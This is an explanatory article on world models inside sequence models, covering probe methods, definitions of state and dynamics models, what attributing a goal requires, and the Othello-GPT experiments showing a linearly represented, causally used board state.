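# World models found by probing sequence models, and what they show about goals

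## What is a world model inside a sequence model, and what is it to attribute a goal?

In research on neural networks, a world model is an internal representation of the situation behind the data that a network processes. The term comes up most often with sequence models, which are networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. Their training data contain only words or moves, but the words describe cities and events, and the moves determine where pieces stand on a board. Researchers have looked inside sequence models for representations of those cities, events and boards, and have found quite a few. How significant these findings are depends on the definition of "world model", and whether they bear on a network's having goals also depends on what counts as a goal.

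### Prediction, activations and the residual stream

A sequence model works on tokens, the units into which its designers cut the data: pieces of words for a language model, or one token per board square for a game model. At each position the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of the whole sequence, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains. For a sequence of just three tokens, $u$, $v$ and $w$, that comes to

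$$P(u,v,w)=P(u)\,P(v\mid u)\,P(w\mid u,v).$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. This objective contains no term for a board or a city. If the network forms a representation of one anyway, the representation presumably helps with prediction.

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, so one would look for a representation of the current situation in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input on the way to its prediction. Most of the networks in this literature are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their layout in a form that suits this kind of search. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, in which attention layers, which move information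 between token positions, alternate with small feed-forward networks. Every layer takes its input from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it, so the vector halfway up the stack can hold much of what the network has computed by then. But there is no general reason to expect a single entry of that vector, such as the 200th, to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. So a fact about the world may well be represented along a direction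 that mixes many entries.

### Probes

Researchers find such directions with probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the fact and record the activations at some layer. They then fit the probe on most of the recorded cases, without changing the network, and score it on the rest.

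The simplest kind is the linear probe. In the notation of Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, it is

$$p_\theta(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and $W$ a matrix of learned weights. For each possible answer, the probe computes one weighted sum of the activations. The softmax then turns the sums into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. A board square that can be black, white or empty needs three such sums.

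A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own:

$$p_\theta(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x)).$$

Here $W_2$ produces a set of intermediate sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ combines what is left. Suppose one direction in the activations records whether a switch is up and another records whether someone has wired the switch in reverse, so that the lamp is lit when exactly one of the two holds. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates "lit" from "unlit", but the ReLU lets a probe with a hidden layer separate them easily. A high score from a nonlinear probe therefore doesn't show whether the network represented the lamp, or represented only the switch and the wiring while the probe computed the lamp's state from them. Much of the argument over particular findings is about which of these happened.

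### Models of how things are and models of how they change

People use "world model" to mean different things, so even a perfect probe would not settle whether a network has one. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the researcher Melanie Mitchell collects several definitions, finds no agreed one, and borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. At the bottom is a lookup table, which holds fixed answers to a fixed set of questions. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows tomorrow's positions. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were heavier.

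The term "world model" has a weak and a strong sense, and the difference matters here. In the weak sense, it means a state model, an internal representation of how the world currently is. In the strong sense, it means a dynamics model, which represents how the world changes, including in response to actions. Authors from robotics usually mean the strong sense. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model by the modelling of state transitions, though it acknowledges that the field has no consensus.

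Within the strong sense, Zhu separates predictors that take the agent's current action as an input, $p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$, from predictors that do not, $p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history so far and $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation. A predictor without the action averages over whatever the people or machines in its training data did, so it can forecast very well and still be of little use for choosing between two actions.

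### A definition that experimenters can test

The most careful attempt to define the weak sense is Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), which uses a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner as an example.

The world $W$ is, in this case, a real living room. The network observes the room only through a camera image, and the function $\alpha: W\to X$ represents the whole process that turns rooms into images. The network is a function $f$ from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$, the motor commands. We can split the network in the middle, so that $f=f_2\circ f_1$, where $f_1$ computes activations $Z$ from the input and $f_2$ computes the output from $Z$. In a transformer, $Z$ can be the residual stream at all token positions after some layer.

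Then add $M$, a simplified image of the world. For the vacuum cleaner, $M$ is the robot's state on a floor plan. One function, $\varphi: W\to M$, takes the real room to the floor plan, and another, $g: Z\to M$, takes the activations to the floor plan. The function $g$ is the probe. The activations contain a world model if

$$\varphi = g\circ f_1\circ\alpha.$$

A person can mark the floor plan by looking at the living room, or get a mark by feeding the camera image through the first half of the network and applying the probe. The condition holds if the two marks agree. Exact agreement is rare in practice, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation, but they caution that an approximate fit is evidence of a model that explains only part of what the network does.

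As it stands, the equation is too easy to satisfy, because for any function $g$ we can define $\varphi$ as $g\circ f_1\circ\alpha$, and the two sides agree by construction. So $\varphi$ has to be simple, which for a messy real world means roughly that a person can understand and apply it. The probe $g$ also has to be simple, because a sufficiently elaborate one could reconstruct the floor plan from the raw camera image, and its success on $Z$ would then show only that the network had not discarded the information. Researchers therefore fix the permitted class of probes in advance, most often the linear ones. Whether a network counts as having a world model depends on that choice, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede that "human-interpretable" is a vague standard for $\varphi$.

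Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it turned out to be a state-of-the-art predictor of whether a review was positive or negative.

| Symbol | Role | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | world | the reviewers and their emotions |
| $\alpha$ | observation | writing and collecting the reviews |
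| $X$ | network input | review text |
| $Z$ | intermediate activations | the neurons' activations |
| $Y$ | output | next character |
| $M$ | simplified image of the world | the writer's sentiment |
| $\varphi$ | from world to image | a person labelling the sentiment |
| $g$ | from activations to image | the value of one neuron |

Three further conditions screen out findings that meet the equation and are still dull.

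A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function computes $M$ directly from the input. Suppose the world is a dynamical system with $n$ variables and the input is a long series of measurements of a single quantity. By a theorem of Floris Takens, under mild conditions, a window of $2n+1$ successive measurements already contains a faithful image of the system. Finding the whole system in the network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network inferred it. Word statistics raise the same worry, since simple linear projections of how often words occur together already give a rough picture of social and geographical facts.

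It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover $M$ from the output. If Radford's team had trained their network to score sentiment, a sentiment neuron just before the output would not have been surprising, because the task would have required it. Some authors instead use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A world model is *causal* if the rest of the network uses it. This isn't guaranteed, because the activations might split into two parts, with the world model in one and $f_2$ using only the other. With enough dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out a simple fact that plays no role in the output. An intervention tests for this by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. When Radford's team held the sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the text was positive.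 Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count this as causal but incomplete, because the neuron determines the tone of the output but not the next character. (They also mention a later paper that questions the neuron's role in prediction, but consider its results unclear.) A *causally complete* world model would determine the output entirely, which they think is possible for small synthetic tasks but unlikely for anything like ChatGPT. They expect general-purpose systems to have at most *local* world models, which hold only for some range of inputs.

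For the causal test in a transformer, experimenters often have to repeat the edit at several layers. Many layers may write to the representation and many may read from it, so a single edit can come after some layers have already used the representation and before others have written to it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately limit their definition in two ways. They leave out the effects of actions, so they define a state model, and they name the joint modelling of states and actions as future work. They also refuse to infer a world model from accuracy. A program could give every tic-tac-toe board position correctly by looking up the move sequence in a table, and it would be odd to say that the program had a model of the game. This refusal seems right for their purpose, because the disputes are mostly about how a system gets its answers and whether those answers will stay correct on inputs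 unlike the ones already tested.

### Attributing a goal

Suppose the vacuum cleaner rolls to its charging dock every evening. To attribute a goal to it is to explain this behaviour by an outcome it pursues, by saying that it goes there *in order to* recharge. For that to be true, something in the robot has to serve as a belief about how things are, such as where the dock is, something has to serve as a preference among outcomes, such as being docked over being stranded, and some process has to turn the two into motion. Belief and preference are different kinds of state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as desired. The robot's floor plan is therefore mistaken if it puts the dock in the wrong corner, but its preference for being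 docked is only unsatisfied, not mistaken, when the robot is stranded in the hall. Philosophers disagree about how much inner structure a system needs to have a goal.

The third part, the process, can take very different forms. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Anything that selects actions has one, and the rule may be as crude as "turn left at walls". Planning is narrower. It means choosing an action by representing what would follow from it and evaluating the result. Zhu gives a standard version for reaching a goal within $H$ steps:

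$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+H},z_{\text{goal}})\big],\qquad z_{k+1}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid z_k,a_k).$$

The agent starts from $z_t$, its representation of the present, predicts where each candidate series of actions would lead, and picks the series predicted to end nearest the goal. It typically carries out only the first action, then takes a new observation and plans again.

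Each part of the goal attribution has a counterpart in this formula. The current representation $z_t$ and the dynamics model $p_\theta$ serve as beliefs, $z_{\text{goal}}$ and the distance measure serve as preferences, and the minimisation uses both to choose an action. A state model supplies only $z_t$. Even if it is causally complete, the robot may have no goal in this sense, because $M$ would also determine every movement if a fixed table mapped floor-plan positions to wheel speeds.

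So a state model covers only the belief part of a goal attribution and leaves the preference and the process open. It might still be evidence for them if networks tended to build detailed models of the world only when those models helped them pursue an outcome. Researchers can investigate whether this is so, and the network they have examined most closely for this purpose is Othello-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves in a board game.

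## How was a board state found inside Othello-GPT?

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and the player with more discs of their colour at the end wins. A short program can work out the whole board from the list of moves, so researchers can always check a probe's output against the correct board. A network trained only on move lists isn't given the board, so it would have to infer the board's contents from the moves.

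### The rules, and why a list of moves hides the board

The difficulty comes from flipping. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place each disc so that it outflanks at least one opposing disc. A disc is outflanked when it is part of an unbroken straight line of opposing discs, in any direction, between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player must then flip all the outflanked discs to their own colour, along every such line, even if it would be better to leave some alone. A player must move if they can outflank a disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, which may happen before the board is full.

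Each square's name is a letter and a number. Play starts with four discs in the centre, and in the layout that Li and colleagues use, D4 and E5 are black while D5 and E4 are white. In a game that begins E3, D3, C4, Black's disc on E3 flips E4, which lies between E3 and E5. White's disc on D3 then flips D4, which lies between D3 and D5. Black's disc on C4 flips D4 back, because D4 now lies between C4 and E4, which the first move turned black. D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although the list of moves doesn't contain "D4".

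It is easy to tell from the list of moves whether a square is occupied, because the list names every square played. The colour of its disc is much harder to work out, because each move's flips depend on earlier flips, so one has to update the board move by move. Players normally alternate, so counting the moves would show who placed each disc, but the lists in this experiment don't mark forfeited turns. After a forfeited turn, the count gives the wrong player, and one can tell only from the state of the board that someone had to pass.

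### Training on moves alone

In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues showed that a language model trained on chess moves usually predicts legal ones and appears to track the board, but they didn't examine what form any internal representation took. Li and colleagues, who presented their study at the ICLR conference in 2023, chose Othello because it has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise.

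Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 entries. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, where no one places a disc during play. All its weights start out random, including those that turn tokens into vectors, so the network starts with no information that C4 is next to C5. It receives a partial game and is trained to predict the next move, with no reward for winning.

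Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Othello-GPT on two sets of games. The "championship" set combines about 140,000 games between human players from two online collections, with a fifth held back for validation. The "synthetic" set has 20 million training games made of random legal moves. To test each copy, they gave it partial games from outside its training data and checked whether its top predicted move was legal. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic copy and 5.17% for the championship copy, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The two sets differ in both size and type of game, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the gap.

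This measure is fairly lenient, because a network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network trained on random games gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. The total stays low for most of a game but rises to 7.1% at move 58. The network has therefore learned the rules well, but not as well as the 0.01% figure suggests.

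Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT had memorised its training games. Black has four possible opening moves in their layout: C5, D6, E3 and F4. They made a new set of 20 million games that left out every game opening with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a fresh copy of the network on it. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02%, which memorised transcripts can't explain. The same board can arise from different orders of moves, so some test positions may still have occurred in training, but the network receives only the moves as input, never a board. The network could still be relying on some more general regularity in the move lists that has nothing to do with a board.

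### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues recorded Othello-GPT's residual stream at the latest move, after each of the eight layers, and used a program to get the true contents of all 64 squares. They trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty, using 80% of the cases for training and the rest for scoring. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

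They also probed a copy of the network with random weights. This copy had learned nothing about Othello, but its activations still carried some information about the moves it received, so it shows how well a probe can do with that information alone. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong after six of the eight layers.

| Probe, and network probed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
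|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random weights | 26.7 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, trained on random games | 21.9 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear, random weights | 25.5 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear, trained on championship games | 12.8 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Nonlinear, trained on random games | 11.3 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

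The linear probes do only a little better on the trained network than on one with random weights, but the nonlinear probes do far better. After layer 7, their error is 1.7% on the trained network, about one square per board, compared with 26.2%, about seventeen squares, on the random one. Accuracy improves from layer to layer up to that point, as one would expect if the network works out the board gradually. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, where they found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

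The probes' accuracy also depends on how long a square has been in its current state. For probes of moderate size, accuracy is lower just after a square changes, higher some moves later, and lower again after a long time without change. A program that kept an exact record of the board would not show this pattern. Li and colleagues take it to mean that the network's representation of a square takes time to update after a change and later fades.

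The weights of the probes are further, weaker evidence. Each square's probe has an associated vector. If we plot the 64 vectors in three dimensions and join those of neighbouring squares, the result for the trained network looks like a grid bent over a ball. The random network's grid is more jumbled but still partly recognisable, so not all of this shape can come from training.

Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the nonlinear probes did not convince her. The probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board from activations that held only a compressed list of moves. Results from the random network partly address this objection. Its activations also carry information about the moves, yet probes of the same kind get about a quarter of the squares wrong, so they can't reconstruct the board from just any encoding of a game. But training might have arranged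 the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use, without the network computing the board. The probe scores can't rule this out, so one has to change the activations and see what the network does.

### Editing one square

In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li explains the idea with a parable. Two friends play Othello by a window, calling out their moves. A crow outside can hear them but can't see the board, and after many games it starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. One of the friends then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current position. The seeds might have nothing to do with the crow's calls. But if someone rearranges them and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must be using them.

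To rearrange the seeds in Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues start from a partial game for which the probes give some board $B$. They choose a target board $B'$ that differs from $B$ in a single square; for example, E6 might be white in $B$ and black in $B'$. Then they adjust the activation vector $x$ at the latest move by gradient descent:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}.$$

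Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's output, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is large when the probe gives the target board little probability. The derivative gives the direction in which a small change to $x$ would raise the loss fastest, so the edit repeatedly takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the opposite direction until the probe predicts the target board. Unlike probe training, this changes the activations and keeps the probe's weights fixed.

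A single edit was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of C4 after the fifth layer, but one layer later the probe gave the original colour again. The new colour held after they repeated the edit at the following layers. The best results came from starting at layer 4 and editing all five layers from there up. Starting earlier changes layers that don't yet have a reliable board, and if the edits start too late, the probe gives the new board but the network has too few layers left to work out the moves that follow from it.

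For the main test they used 1,000 cases in which the target board could occur in real play and 1,000 in which it could not, for example because its discs formed two separate blocks. In each case they compared the $N$ legal moves on the target board with the $N$ moves that the edited network rated most probable. The error is the number of illegal moves in the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Since both lists have $N$ moves, each illegal move in the network's list displaces a legal one and adds two to the error.

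| Target boards | Average error without the edit | Average error with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An average of 0.12 means that the edited network listed at least one wrong move in at most 6% of cases. The share is lower if some cases had several wrong moves. Without the edit, the network's predictions still fit the old board.

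These results are much stronger evidence of a board state inside the network than the probe scores are. Li and colleagues trained the probes only to classify the contents of squares, without information about which moves are legal. If the board existed only in the probe's calculations, we wouldn't expect an edit that changes the probe's output to also change the network's predicted moves as the rules require. The unreachable boards strengthen the argument because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow. The board state is therefore causal, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define the term.

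A single activation vector encodes all 64 squares, so an edit that turns E6 black could also change other squares. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changes in the probe's predictions for the other squares, with several weights. The penalty brought no clear benefit. In the setting they tested, the average error was 0.22 without it and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it. This suggests side effects were not a large problem, at least for edits to a single square.

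Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) later repeated the intervention with a simpler edit in *MetaOthello*. They take the weight vector of a linear probe for a given square and state, multiply it by a constant and add it to the activations at all eight layers at once. They use this to change a disc's owner or remove the disc from the network's board. Editing every layer makes the effect as strong as possible, but they acknowledge it may be more than necessary.

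### Which squares a prediction depends on

The same edit can show which parts of the board matter for a particular move. Suppose the network's first choice is D6. Li and colleagues record the probability it gives to D6, then run it again while editing the disc on D4 from white to black, and record the probability once more. The drop is the score of D4:

$$S_{\mathrm{D4}} = p_{\text{unedited}}(\mathrm{D6}) - p_{\text{edited}}(\mathrm{D6}).$$

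Li and colleagues repeat this for the other occupied squares and colour each one by its score to make what they call a latent saliency map. An ordinary saliency map would show how much the output depends on each move in the input. This one shows how much the output depends on each square of the board that the network has computed from those moves.

For the network trained on random games, the high scores fall almost exactly on the squares that make the move legal, which hold the opposing discs in the line and the player's own disc at its far end. Someone who didn't know Othello might be able to work out the flanking rule from enough of these maps.

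The maps can miss squares that matter to a move, because each score comes from changing only one square. For example, Black's new disc might outflank two white discs in a line. If the nearer one is changed to black, the new disc no longer outflanks anything on that line. If the farther one is changed instead, the nearer one still lies between two black discs, so the move stays legal and the farther disc gets a low score even though the move would flip it. Similarly, if a move outflanks discs along two lines, breaking either line leaves the other intact, so the discs on both lines may get low scores. The network may therefore use a square even if its score is low.

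The maps for the championship network are more diffuse. Squares that determine legality usually score high, but so do many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert players choose moves by looking at the whole board. That may well be right, but probes also recover the board less accurately from the championship network, with an error of at least 9.4%, and edits based on less accurate probes could well produce noisier maps. Checking whether the extra squares matter to strong players would help separate the two explanations.

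### Seven more networks, and a match without labels

The evidence so far comes from small networks of similar design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, an ICLR workshop paper, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models (GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5) to predict Othello moves from the preceding ones. They concluded that all seven learn the game and form a representation of the board's layout.

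Their method borrows from research on matching words across languages. Suppose every English word and every French word has a vector, and each language's vectors are computed only from texts in that language. If words relate to one another in similar ways in both languages, one set of vectors can be rotated until it roughly fits the other, which puts "chien" near "dog" without using a dictionary. Yuan and Søgaard apply similar tools to the features that the networks have learned and the positions on an Othello board. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the two without supervision, meaning that the matching procedure was given no information about which feature belongs to which square. They also found that the networks' board features are very similar to one another, despite large differences in architecture and size.

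Matching without paired examples provides a different kind of evidence from a probe's score. A probe learns from activations paired with the right answers, so Mitchell could suspect that the probe, rather than the network, had worked out the board state. Because the matching procedure never receives such pairs, it can succeed only if the network's features are already arranged somewhat like the board, which makes her objection to it much weaker.

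However, a board's layout is easier to learn than its state. D4 is next to D5 in every game, but the colour of the disc on D4 can change from one move to the next. Every legal move also lands beside an occupied square, so the move lists probably contain enough information for a network to learn which squares are neighbours without tracking any flips. Yuan and Søgaard's result makes it likely that many kinds of sequence model would learn the board's geometry from lists of moves. The probes and edits on Othello-GPT remain the better evidence that a network also tracks which discs are black and which are white.

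## Is the board represented linearly or nonlinearly?

Othello-GPT seems to track which pieces belong to the player to move, rather than which are black or white. When Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty, only nonlinear probes could recover the board state. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead labelled the squares mine, theirs or empty from that player's view, and a linear probe got more than 99% of them right.

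### Why colour defeats a weighted sum

For a square with a disc on it, let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If black is +1 and white is −1, the disc's colour is the product $m\times t$.

| To move | Disc belongs to | $m$ | $t$ | $m\times t$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
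| Black | opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | player to move | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour would need weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $k$ that make $am+bt+k$ positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white ones. The black rows require $a+b+k>0$ and $-a-b+k>0$, and adding these gives $k>0$. The white rows require $-a+b+k<0$ and $a-b+k<0$, and adding these gives $k<0$. Since $k$ cannot be both positive and negative, no linear probe works. This is the same problem as the lamp with the reversible wiring, and a probe with a hidden layer can solve it.

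The linear colour probes are about 75% accurate at every layer, which fits this account well. In an average position, about half the squares have a disc on them, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned each disc a colour at random would be right about 75% of the time.

It also makes sense for the network to represent $m$. If we swap the colour of every disc, Black's legal moves become White's. A network that predicts both players' moves can use the same weights for both if it represents discs as "mine" and "theirs".

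### The neuron that gave the clue

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, March 2023) traces the idea to a single neuron. On odd moves, when Black plays, the neuron seemed to respond when D2 was white and E3 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases D2 held an opposing disc and E3 held one of the player's own. The neuron also raised the network's score for C1, the next square along that diagonal, where a new disc would outflank the one on D2. So it seemed to detect when a move to C1 would flank a disc along this diagonal, whichever player was to move.

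Nanda then trained two linear probes with the ordinary colour labels, one only on odd moves and the other only on even moves, and both were nearly perfect. This matches the table, because $t$ is constant within each group, so colour equals $m$ on all of Black's turns and $-m$ on all of White's. The two probes' directions were nearly the negatives of each other, and the odd-move probe worked fairly well on even moves once Nanda swapped its answers. A single linear probe trained on all moves has to use one direction for both groups, even though they need opposite directions.

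Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had picked up two linear features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and combined them itself. Before the result, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, had thought the representation was nonlinear.

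The guess also explains why Li and colleagues' edits worked even though they used colour labels. Each edit applies to one position, where $t$ is fixed, so turning a black disc white also changes whose disc it is. Their evidence that the network uses a board state therefore still holds, but their account of how the network represents that state has to change.

### Accuracy by layer

For the full study, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained one linear probe per layer on all moves, using relative labels, and tested the probes on 1,000 unseen games. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got right. Each row is a point in the residual stream, numbered from earliest to latest.

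| Point | Linear probe, colour labels | Nonlinear probe, colour labels | Linear probe, relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The last column is probably offset by one layer from the other two, with the relative probe's results starting after layer 1 and the colour probes' results starting at the embedding. Before the first layer, the vector at the latest move contains only that move and its place in the game, which can't be enough to get 90.9% of the board right. Moving the last column down by one row doesn't change the result, since the linear relative probe is still more accurate than the nonlinear colour probe at every depth.

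Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) avoid the problem in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They trained their own eight-layer network and probed the same layers with both sets of labels. After layer 1, the linear probe was right on 75.7% of squares with colour labels and 90.8% with relative labels. After layer 8, the figures were 74.9% and 99.5%.

Both studies also found attention heads that suggest how the network determines ownership without first determining colour. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to play, and others only to the opponent's. Unless someone has passed, counting back in steps of two is enough to separate the two players' moves.

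### Editing the board with a single vector

The linear probes allow a much simpler edit than gradient descent. To change a square, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg add a fixed vector to the activations at every layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x+\alpha\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on that square, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They used the same kind of test as Li and colleagues, with 1,000 cases, and scored it by the same count of wrong and missing moves. They also added a task in which they erased a disc from the board.

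| Edit | Average error, no edit | Gradient descent on nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simplicity of the edit matters more than the difference between 0.10 and 0.12, which is too small to matter much. Gradient descent can change the activations in any way that alters the probe's output, so it might succeed by a route that the network never uses in ordinary play. An edit with a fixed vector is much less likely to do that. The same vector also makes a disc "mine" whether Black or White is to move, as we'd expect if the later layers use ownership.

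### Empty squares and flipped squares

Whether a square is empty is much easier to compute, since the list names every square played, and the network seems to do this in its first layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg examined what that layer's attention heads write to the residual stream when they attend to a move. On average, the best-matching head wrote a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.86 to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, where −1 means exactly opposite. In effect, the heads write "not empty" for every square played. The probe's accuracy at telling empty from filled squares rises from 76.8% before these heads to 98.9% just after them.

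They also found linear directions for which discs the latest move flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". For this reason they report the F1 score, which combines the share of "flipped" predictions that are correct with the share of flipped discs that the probe detects. The score rises from 75 at the first point they probed to 97 at the sixth. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc, the average error against the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The edit worked, but less well than adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction.

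It is surprising that the network represents flips at all. A simple program would keep a board and apply the flips after each move, but an eight-layer transformer can't process sixty moves one at a time like that. Finding that the network represents flips doesn't explain how it computes the board.

### Networks with one layer

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, down to one layer with a single attention head. Even the smallest played a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe on the first layer was about 91% accurate in networks with one, four or eight layers. Part of that accuracy doesn't depend on tracking flips, because some discs still belong to the player who placed them.

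They then edited the board state at one layer at a time and checked whether the network's next-move scores became more like those for the target board. The edits had no useful effect in the one-layer networks, but in a network with four layers and one head per layer they worked about as well as in the full-sized one. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were close to their most accurate.

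Some of this follows from the design of a transformer. After the final layer, little remains except a step that turns the residual stream into move scores by weighted sums. Whether a move is legal depends on a combination of several squares, which a weighted sum can't check. So an edit after the only layer of a one-layer network comes too late to change which moves the network treats as legal, even if that layer computed something like a board. Still, the one-layer networks are a good example of a state model that a linear probe can read but the rest of the network doesn't use, so it isn't causal in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms.

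### Structure among the directions

An ordinary linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each of 64 squares. Nothing in it records that "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" have something in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build all 192 from shared parts. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label (mine, theirs or empty). A learned linear map $M$ turns the activations $h$ into a matrix $B$, and the score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

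$$\ell_{s,c}=r_s^{\top}B\,f_c,\qquad B=M(h).$$

This probe reaches 99% accuracy when each square vector has 52 numbers and each label vector has two. At that size it has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Accuracy falls when each label vector has only one number, which makes sense because one dimension is needed to separate empty from filled squares and another to separate mine from theirs.

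Lee and colleagues tested whether the saving means only that the 192 directions are redundant. They compressed the linear probes to the same number of parameters with a standard method that keeps the most important dimensions and ignores squares and labels. The compressed probes reached only 85%. So the directions have some structure that fits the division into squares and labels and that general compression doesn't use.

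The square vectors also reflect the geometry of the board. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the nearest vectors to each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. To see how much of this came from the board positions themselves, they trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for each square and its contents. Distance then explained 24% of the variation. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the positions that arise in play, but more than half seems to come from the network.

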